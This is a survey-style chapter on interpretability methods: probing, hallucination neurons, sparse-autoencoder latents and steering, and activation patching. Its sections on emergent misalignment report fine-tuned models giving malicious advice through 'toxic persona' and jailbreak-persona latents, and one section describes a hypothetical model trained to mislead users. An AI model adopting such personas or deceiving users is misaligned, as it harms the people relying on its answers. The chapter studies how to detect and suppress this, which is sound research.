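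Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use decodable information to correct mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered medical exam questions ten times each, reasoning at length. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model had got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. A linear probe told these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. The signal was weak, since always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of error equal weight, was 62.3%. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 71.6% as balanced accuracy.)

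Liu then tested 29 ways of adding fixed directions to the residual stream on 1,273 questions. None reliably improved accuracy. In the main test of directions matched to the type of error, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of answers, so it wasn't too weak to have an effect, but it didn't correct more answers than it made wrong. The same code successfully steered refusals.

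Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with computation the model needs to answer correctly. Timing may also help explain the result, because the probe used the last token of the finished response, when the wrong answer was already in the text. At the end of the prompt, before the model had started to answer, a probe scored only 54.4%, where chance was 50%. Much of the signal could therefore be a result of reasoning that had already gone wrong.

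The result applies only to fixed linear steering. A small nonlinear network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Probes can also be useful without any intervention. Liu used a separate probe for correctness and dropped the 40% of test questions whose answers scored lowest. Accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

Other decodable properties can be used to control the model's output. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction in Qwen 3.5-2B that separates English from Chinese and added it at layer 18 while the model was answering in English. The output became 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% when a random direction of the same length was added. We can't predict from a high probe score whether a property will give control, as output language did and Liu's medical errors did not.

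### Hallucination neurons

The claim that a few neurons are responsible for hallucination has been studied in detail and then closely re-examined. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's MLP neurons, which it called H-Neurons, could predict whether an answer was made up. It reported this for six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

To find them, the group asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron j, they measured

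cⱼ = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the output of the whole MLP block and hⱼ is the part that comes from neuron j. They averaged this over the tokens that contained the actual answer, and separately over the remaining tokens. Gao and colleagues describe the measure as "causal efficacy", but it records only the size of a neuron's contribution. It doesn't show whether the contribution pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

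The group then trained a linear classifier to pick out the answer tokens of wrong answers from everything else. The training minimised

−log-likelihood + λ‖θ‖₁

where θ holds one weight per neuron. The second term, called an L1 penalty, works as it does in training an SAE and drives nearly all the weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. To choose λ, the group looked for a value that gave accurate detection and also kept performance on trivia questions high when they switched off the selected neurons.

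On new trivia answers from Gemma 3 27B, half of them wrong, the H-Neuron classifier told right answers from wrong ones with 83.6% accuracy. A classifier using the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 65.2%, so the signal extends well beyond the H-Neurons. The H-Neuron classifier usually also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist. But for Llama 3.1 8B, it scored only 43.1% on questions about nonexistent things, below the random neurons' 50.6%.

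To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's doubts and comply with harmful requests, though the trend was uneven in some models. They concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. The experiment is evidence that the neurons can influence compliance, but weaker evidence that they produce the ordinary factual errors used to identify them.

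They also concluded that the neurons originate in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Their classifiers still predicted errors in the base models, and instruction tuning had changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons, so it probably didn't create the signal in these weights. But the evidence from the base models is again a correlation, so it doesn't show that the neurons cause hallucination there.

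### Testing whether the neurons are special

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. Each has 348,160 MLP neurons. For Gemma, the L1 classifier kept nine neurons on trivia questions, eight on biomedical questions and four on questions people had typed into a search engine. It detected wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.811, 0.974 and 0.628, respectively.

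The group says that these results exceed the original ones on the first two datasets, but its figures are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original ones are differences in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons, so the two can't be compared. The new study's balanced accuracy can be compared more fairly with the original accuracy, because half the answers in each of the original test sets were wrong. For Gemma 3 4B, balanced accuracy was much higher than the original accuracy on biomedical questions (91.6% against 71.0%), but lower on trivia (71.2% against 76.9%) and on search questions (62.9% against 70.7%). Much of the biomedical gain probably comes from training a classifier on biomedical questions. Gao and colleagues trained theirs only on trivia, and the new study's own trivia classifier scored 78.1% on biomedical questions.

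The main doubt is that the selected neurons may not be special, because an L1 penalty can lead to an arbitrary choice among neurons that carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always have equal values and the classifier gives them weights a and b. Its predictions depend only on a + b. If the sum has to be 1, the L1 penalty |a| + |b| is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for a half each, so a little noise in the data can give one neuron all the weight and the other none. An L2 penalty, a² + b², is smallest when the two share the weight equally.

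Cavus and colleagues ran three checks on the neurons selected in Gemma. First, they counted how many had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron outside the selected set. Second, they drew new training sets at random from the original data, repeated the selection five times and compared the results by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Third, they retrained the classifier with an L2 penalty and checked whether the same neurons ranked highest. The trivia results come from a second run, which selected ten neurons.

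| Check | Level that raises doubt | Trivia | Biomedical | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a close correlate outside the set | above about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average similarity between repeated selections | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| L1 neurons also at the top of the L2 ranking | below 50% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

All nine results fall on the doubtful side of their thresholds, one of them only narrowly. A similarity of 0.47 means that two sets of ten share about six neurons. The thresholds are rules of thumb. The first row would be easier to judge alongside the same count for random neurons, since close correlates may be common throughout the network. The bottom row is the strongest evidence for doubt, because a different penalty on the same data selects almost entirely different neurons.

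The group also switched the selected neurons off and compared the effect with switching off random neurons from the same layers. In Gemma, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2% without the H-Neurons and to 48.2% without the random ones. In MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7% without the H-Neurons but rose to 50.4% without the random ones. Cavus and colleagues present this as a significant causal effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares the model without H-Neurons to the unaltered model, not to the model without random neurons. In Gemma, the untested difference between removing H-Neurons and removing random ones is one percentage point.

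Another problem is that accuracy went down without the hallucination neurons, when one would expect fewer wrong answers. The scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model admitted ignorance more often or just became worse at trivia.

The trivia and biomedical selections shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three selections. The classifiers transferred better than the neurons did. The one trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on search questions. Most likely, information about whether an answer is wrong is spread over many correlated neurons, and each run of the L1 classifier returns one of many small sets from which it can be decoded. A few neurons are enough to decode the information, but there is little evidence that it is mainly in those neurons.

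### Probing a network with random weights

Comparing selected neurons with random ones assumes that the trained network has something to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and applied the usual methods to a network that had learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

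Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Unlike the salmon, a random network receives relevant information. It turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn that the vectors for words like "awful" tend to come from bad reviews. The probe's success therefore comes from information in the text, not from training the network.

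As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher randomises the weights B times, trains a new probe on each random network and calculates

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of random networks whose probe does at least as well as the one on the trained network. With the 20 random networks that the group used, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the trained network has to beat all 20.

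On film reviews, the probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer passed the new test. The advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, so a test with more random networks might find a real difference there. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed, which is also where earlier studies had found the highest scores. With 20 random networks, no p-value can be lower than 0.048, so the test is too coarse to correct for trying a dozen layers.

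Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar. A network that passes has learned something that makes the property easier to decode, but it may not use the property. More broadly, they propose treating any explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which explanations they are choosing between and how they measure error, and report every explanation that fits about equally well. For hallucination neurons, they would report every set of neurons that predicts errors about as accurately as the first set found.

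## Explaining behaviour by features and directions

If many different sets of neurons predict hallucination about equally well, looking for the right set may be a mistake. Researchers can instead explain a model's behaviour by what its activations represent, regardless of which neurons carry the representation. On this view, a fine-tuned model gives bad advice because its activations represent something like a malicious character, and it matters less which heads and MLPs compute this. Researchers have developed the most detailed explanations of this kind for emergent misalignment.

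### Representations as the unit of explanation

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, took the idea from neuroscience, which has two competing views of cognition. The Sherringtonian view explains thought as one would explain a reflex, by the signals that particular neurons pass along particular connections. The Hopfieldian view explains it by the activity of whole populations of neurons. On this view, the state of a population is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and thinking is movement through that space. The connections between neurons help to explain how the space arises, but an explanation of the behaviour can leave them out. Zou and colleagues class mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into circuits, as Sherringtonian, and propose a Hopfieldian counterpart.

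The best argument for this approach is that many mechanisms can produce the same state. If the residual stream has a component of 10 along some direction after layer 31, the remaining layers receive the same vector whether one MLP contributed all 10 or ten heads contributed 1 each. An explanation that refers to the direction covers both cases, but one that lists heads and MLPs has to be rewritten for each model and possibly for each prompt.

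Zou and colleagues also cite evidence from damaged networks. ResNets, which are image networks whose layers add to a running total as a transformer's do, still work surprisingly well after losing whole layers, and later studies found similar robustness in language models. The group calls this incompatible with a purely circuit-based account, which goes too far, because a circuit with a backup also survives the loss of one part. The results do count against accounts in which every part is indispensable.

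The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) calls the two steps of this approach reading and control. To read a concept such as honesty, researchers run the model on contrasting prompts, record the activations and fit a linear model that gives the concept's direction. To control the model, they change its activations along that direction. Zou and colleagues used methods of this kind to raise accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. Reading is a form of probing and has the same weaknesses, so evidence that a direction affects behaviour has to come from control.

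### From activation changes to steering

Wang and colleagues applied both steps to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, with an SAE in place of contrasting prompts. They trained the SAE on the model's middle-layer activations for text from its pre-training data, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts and calculated how much each latent's average activation had changed.
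2. They ranked the latents by this change and kept the 1,000 that had risen most, out of 2.1 million.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 in turn, at every token, and had another language model grade the answers. For the most promising latents they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten latents remained.
4. They interpreted these ten by looking at the texts on which each was most active.

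The first two steps show that fine-tuning changed the latents, because the researchers controlled the fine-tuning, but they give only correlational evidence about what produces the misaligned answers. The third step gives causal evidence, since it changes the latent and measures the behaviour. The fourth is correlational again, so the evidence for the name given to a latent is weaker than the evidence for its effect.

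Each latent's number is its rank in the second step, and the ranks show that this step is a rough filter. The latent that steered most strongly was #10, which the group called the toxic persona. The other nine latents on the final list ranked from 31 to 573. The nine latents that rose more than #10 didn't make the list, and latents outside the first 1,000 weren't eligible for it.

The toxic persona latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play one. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models makes them behave better. The increase in its activation also separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones without error.

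However, when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning. It also means that a moderate rise in the latent's activation isn't enough to produce misaligned answers.

No single latent accounts for the whole behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make it less factually accurate, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce false answers. The group profiled the misbehaviour of each fine-tuned model, and none of these profiles matched the one from steering with any single latent. They suggest that explaining how these features interact may require circuit-level analysis, which representation-based accounts try to do without.

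### Choosing features by attribution

Ranking latents by how much they change can miss the influential ones. It also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, dealt with both problems by estimating how much each latent contributed to an answer that the model actually gave. Their question was how much less likely the answer would become if the activation along the latent's direction returned to its average. A direct measurement takes a separate run for each latent, so they used a first-order approximation:

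δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The vector g is the gradient of the loss, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. The term −(g · d) measures how strongly a small push along d would favour the answer, and (a − ā) · d measures how far the activation is above its average in that direction.

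Suppose that increasing a latent's activation by one unit lowers the loss by 0.5, and that the activation is two units above average. Then δ is 1, so returning the activation to its average would raise the loss by about 1. δ is zero for a latent that is ten units above average but has no influence on the answer, and also for a latent that strongly influences the answer but is at its average level. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make the same distinction between attribution, which is meant to identify latents that did produce the answer, and a gradient alone, which identifies latents that could produce one.

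They tested the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they collected pairs of answers to the same prompt, one good and one bad, 35 for the first model and 148 for the second. They then compared the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between bad and good answers with the 100 whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

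This is good evidence that activation change is a worse guide to influence than attribution. It is weaker evidence that the attributions are accurate, because the experiment tested steering, while the formula approximates the effect of returning an activation to its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the approximation is poor when the gradient changes between the actual activation and the average, which can happen if the output has levelled off.

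The same latent ranked first by attribution in both models. It is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive and extreme language, so the researchers called it "provocative". It also had the strongest steering effect in both cases, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Both models may produce bad answers through this latent, but something else has to determine which kind of bad answer appears, so it would be odd to say that the latent stores either behaviour.

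### What steering measures

Vetter and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 3 27B that they named Harmful Jailbreak Persona. When they added it to a well-behaved copy of the model, 62% of the answers were misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice had reached at most 35%. The 62% therefore cannot be the latent's contribution to the misalignment caused by fine-tuning.

The 62% depends on the strength the experimenters chose. They tried a range of strengths and reported the one that gave the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. This procedure doesn't tie the strength to how much fine-tuning had raised the latent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the best latent reached 16%, less than any of the three fine-tuned versions (21% to 27%). We can't tell from this whether the latent accounts for most of the behaviour in Qwen or little of it.

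The latent's natural contribution is its indirect effect in the misaligned model, measured by holding it at the value it has in the well-behaved copy on the same text:

contribution = m(misaligned) − m(misaligned | do(z = z_aligned))

where m is the rate of misaligned answers and z the latent's activation. Steering answers a different question, namely what happens to the well-behaved model when z goes up by an amount α:

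steering effect = m(aligned | do(z = z_aligned + α)) − m(aligned)

The results could agree if α equalled the natural rise and the latent had the same effect in both models. But steering usually adds the same amount at every token, including tokens where the latent would have been inactive. The added direction can also overlap with other latents' directions. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their strongest persona latents were more similar to each other than the directions of random latents are.

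Steering does show that the model can respond specifically to a direction. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random latents from the 200 that had risen most. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen, the random latents' best rates of coherent misalignment averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for latents the group had picked for their meaning. A plausible label therefore makes success more likely, but only 25 of the 126 picked latents across the four models produced any misalignment.

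Subtracting a latent has a similar problem, because it can push the activation below its normal level instead of only undoing the rise. If steering measured a latent's share of the behaviour, subtracting the latents that induce the most misalignment should also suppress it the most. The strongest inducers in Qwen and Gemma 2 9B did not do this consistently across the medical, legal and security versions.

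OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found an even clearer asymmetry among the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most in GPT-4o. Several of them concern answering questions or giving advice. The one that fell most is unusually active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with incoherence also below 1%. But many of the latents that were best at realigning models produced little misalignment when subtracted from the original model, whereas the persona latents could both cause misalignment and reduce it.

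OpenAI describes the persona latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protective features. The experiments fit this description, but they also fit a simpler one, in which a strong push towards ordinary assistant behaviour overrides whatever causes the misalignment. If so, reducing misalignment by raising the assistant latents doesn't show that their fall during fine-tuning helped cause it. A better test of whether the fall contributes would be to lower the assistant latents and raise the persona latents together, by the same amounts as fine-tuning does.

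### Keeping features down during training

Another way to test a feature is to stop fine-tuning from using it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with 20 latents at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. They chose latents that could induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice again, this time minimising

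L = L_task + λ L_block

where L_task is the usual training loss. For latents that had risen in the misaligned model, L_block penalises any increase above the original model's value on the same text, and for latents that had fallen it penalises any decrease. The penalty ignores changes in the other direction, and λ sets its weight.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With λ at 1,000, the rate was 21%, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as reliably as before. With λ at 100,000, it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were now incoherent. Penalising random latents, or latents chosen only because their activations had changed, gave partial protection in some cases and little or none in others. So choosing latents by their causal effect made the penalty more effective, and the model could learn the narrow task of giving bad financial advice without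 a large rise in these particular latents.

These results came after one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations: the latents' meanings had drifted, the signal was passing through other features at or before layer 20, or the later layers had learned to produce the behaviour on their own.

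To test the role of the later layers, they froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the rest. Misalignment still returned, so changes in the later layers aren't necessary for it. They also copied activations from the original model into the relapsed one. Replacing the layer 20 activations at each token of the answer eliminated misalignment, even though the later layers kept the relapsed model's weights. The later layers therefore depended on something in the layer 20 activations, though it could have originated in an earlier layer.

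In another test, they replaced activations only at the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time. Replacements in early layers reduced misalignment more than replacements in late ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu take this as further evidence that the signal arises early. But the difference may be partly because early replacements affect more layers. A replacement at layer 5 affects the keys and values that the answer's tokens read in every later layer, while a replacement at layer 30 affects only those in the last two.

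The best evidence that misalignment returned through other features came from repeating the search on the model after it had returned. This found new latents at layer 20 that could steer the behaviour, and blocking them along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower throughout longer training. The evidence that the latents' meanings did not change is weaker. It consists mainly of earlier work on SAEs and the fact that this SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which it could do even if a latent's effect on the output had changed.

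Training therefore readily produced emergent misalignment through the 20 latents, but it produced the behaviour through other latents when use of the first set was penalised. This result contradicts the claim that these 20 directions store emergent misalignment. An account based on representations might still hold if the replacement latents represent the same sort of character. If they represent something unrelated, the content of the first set mattered less than it seemed to.

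Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocked a larger target in Qwen 2.5 14B. To find it, Nadaf had the unmodified chat model read identical answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer text didn't change, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four unrelated fields, including computer code, Nadaf summarised the differences with four directions. The sets of directions overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

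Removing this persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the unmodified model produced up to 45.4% misalignment. But the model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, scoring zero for giving it, compared with 0.90 normally. The experiment therefore can't show that the subspace specifically causes narrow training to generalise into broad misalignment.

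Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the same subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated answers, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared. The subspace may be needed for the behaviour to form but carry only part of it afterwards, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention. Nadaf's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### The persona selection model

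Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), generalise these findings into an account of chatbots as a whole in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting what people in it will say, and that later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. One can then predict the effect of a training example by asking what kind of character would give that answer. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training a model to do this should make the Assistant more malicious in general.

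The account explains why context can change what a model learns from the same data. If the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and models trained on such examples don't become broadly misaligned. This would be hard to explain if only the code mattered. But a benign context doesn't always prevent misalignment. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the same code was presented as educational material.

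Marks and colleagues also rely on evidence that models reuse features. SAEs trained on a model before its chat training usually still work well afterwards, which suggests that many of the model's features survive. The toxic persona latent responds to villains in ordinary text as well as to misaligned answers. Marks and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who found directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy that shift in the same way whether a prompt or fine-tuning brings out the trait. Lu and colleagues found a direction associated with the Assistant that already existed before chat training, when it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

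They acknowledge that features from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would mostly find reused features because those are the ones they can recognise. This is the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. Some features appear only after chat training, including those for refusing requests and for answering questions about the model's own emotions. In one comparison, these new features made up less than 1% of the total, but they could still have a large effect.

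Marks and colleagues leave open whether personas explain everything an AI assistant does, and give an example where personas might not. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the behaviour would depend on the mechanism that chooses between characters. The system would mislead the user although neither character lies, and a search for a deception feature could find nothing.

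### What a reused feature says about storage

An increase in an existing feature's activity after fine-tuning does not by itself show that the behaviour was in the model all along, because the result depends partly on the method. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on pre-training text because they expected the important features to form there. A fixed list of existing latents can show which of them became more or less active, but it cannot reveal a feature that fine-tuning created. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest tools that compare two models by fitting features to both.

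Nadaf's subspace is better evidence that something relevant existed before any misaligned fine-tuning, because Nadaf defined it beforehand and then showed that it affected the outcome. But it came from a model that had already had chat training, so it may not date from pre-training.

A feature that existed before fine-tuning can become more active in two ways. Fine-tuning might change earlier weights so that the feature's existing mechanism activates more often. Or it might change a layer so that it writes the feature's direction into the residual stream without using that mechanism. The rise in activation could look the same in both cases, but the changed weights would have different functions and might be in different layers.

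In one experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned only the matrices that write into the residual stream and removed the part of each update that would have made them write along the persona subspace. Misalignment still reached 26.6%, compared with 26.7% for unrestricted updates to the same matrices, so writing directly to the subspace was unnecessary. When Nadaf kept only the part of each update that wrote along the subspace, misalignment reached 11.5%, so direct writing could apparently produce some of the behaviour. In misaligned models that other researchers had released, the persona component made up just 0.3% of the total weight change, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment. A direction in the activations that strongly affects behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to which weights fine-tuning changed.

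Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link an existing character to the role of the assistant. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated their misalignment latents, and found many descriptions of villains and stories of domination. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a latent raised that latent's activation in 21 of 23 cases, but the models' answers often came to resemble web pages, and human-written text didn't produce coherent misalignment. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another language model wrote from the same kind of material did produce it, in up to 10.4% of answers. Pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style, so the link remains an interpretation.

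If fine-tuning reuses a villain that the model could already represent, the part that fine-tuning adds is whatever makes that villain answer as the assistant. Such reuse is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning created the whole behaviour from scratch, but it is little help in locating the added part.

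## How activation patching and causal tracing locate a behaviour

Activation patching directly tests which parts of a network cause a behaviour. The researcher replaces the activations in one part of the network with those the same network computed on another prompt, then measures how much of the behaviour transfers. Because the network computed these values itself, patching stays closer to its normal operation than steering, in which the researcher chooses the direction and strength of the change.

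### The procedure and its score

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find where a model handles the landmark, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations. This is the clean run, in which the model prefers "Rome".
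2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt. This is the corrupted run, in which it prefers "Paris".
3. Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as one MLP block's output at one token, with the value from the clean run. Later layers then compute as usual.
4. Score how far the output has moved back towards "Rome".
5. Repeat the last two steps for every other site.

A common measure m is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The normalised recovery is

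R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose m is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch. Then R = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has recovered half of the difference. A patch that does nothing scores 0 and one that fully restores the clean output scores 1, though scores can fall outside this range. The scores of different sites don't have to add up to 1, because if the same signal passes through five layers in turn, a patch at any of the five could recover all of it.

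The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would find sites that carry the language. Patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country would find sites that determine which fact the model recalls. A site that performs the same function on both prompts scores zero, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

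### Restoring a signal and removing it

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the behaviour in that context. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the site is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and show with two small circuits that they can disagree. In each circuit, two components a and b are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run:

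| Behaviour occurs when | Restore a or b alone | Remove a or b alone |
|---|---|---|
| a and b are both on | No effect | Behaviour stops |
| a or b is on | Behaviour returns | No effect |

The bottom row is network C from the earlier example, where removing one component at a time finds neither of them. In the top row, restoring one component at a time finds neither. In a transformer, "and" can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and "or" can arise when a backup head does the same job as another head.

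The order of the layers matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, removal identifies the head, the neuron and both words' initial vectors. Restoration identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output alone leaves "Peace" corrupted.

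When a neuron reads the output of an earlier attention head, patching in the neuron's clean value can fully restore the behaviour because that value already reflects the head's output. A high recovery score therefore can't show whether a site computed the signal or received it. Path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves its other inputs alone, can trace the signal further back. It can also distinguish a component that relays a signal from one that only amplifies it.

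### Causal tracing of facts

Mueller and colleagues recount that researchers were already measuring the indirect effects of single neurons and attention heads by 2020. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) is the founding study of where a language model stores its facts. In it, Meng, Bau and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. For example, the model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

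Instead of using a second prompt, causal tracing adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three times that of the model's word vectors. In the original experiments, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The method then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the residual stream to its clean value at one token after one layer.

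Restoring states had the largest effects in two regions. One was in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring the state at layer 15 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 points, or 47% of what the noise had removed. Restoring the outputs of particular blocks at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention blocks. Attention blocks had more effect at the end of the prompt.

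The restored state at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers had added, so the peak alone doesn't show that the MLPs around it matter. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored states again while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so that a restored state could affect the answer only through paths that bypassed those MLPs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed produced no such pattern. This is good evidence that, on these prompts, the middle MLPs process the subject in a way that is essential for producing the answer.

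### From mediation to storage

These results show that the middle MLPs mediate recall. Meng and colleagues hypothesise that these MLPs also store the facts in their weights. Each middle MLP would receive a representation of the subject and output facts it has memorised about that subject, and attention in later layers would copy the accumulated facts to the end of the prompt.

The tracing results fit this account but don't require it, because the experiment changed only activations, not weights. The middle MLPs might instead combine the tokens of "Space Needle" into a representation of a particular landmark, while later layers supply "Seattle". Noise would still disrupt recognition of the landmark, and restoring the middle layers' activations would still repair it, so the trace could have the same peak. The trace also doesn't identify a particular MLP, and Meng and colleagues conjecture that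 any of the middle ones could store any given fact equally well. They accepted that storage needed a separate test, and then edited the weights of one middle MLP.

### A shortcut with gradients

Patching takes a separate run of the model for each site and each prompt. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion sites if each neuron counts once per token, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a is a site's activation in the run that the researcher wants to patch, and a′ is its value in the other run, the estimate is

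effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes for very small changes in a, and the formula assumes that this rate holds all the way to a′. Two forward passes provide the activations, and one backward pass provides every gradient. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution score for SAE latents uses the same approximation, with an average activation in place of a′.

The linear estimate fails when the slope changes between the original and patched values. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and its weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the first token's score minus the second's. At x = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. If a patch moves x to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the linear estimate gives a fall of only 0.03. A researcher relying on the estimate would then dismiss a site where the patch redirects almost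 all of the head's attention.

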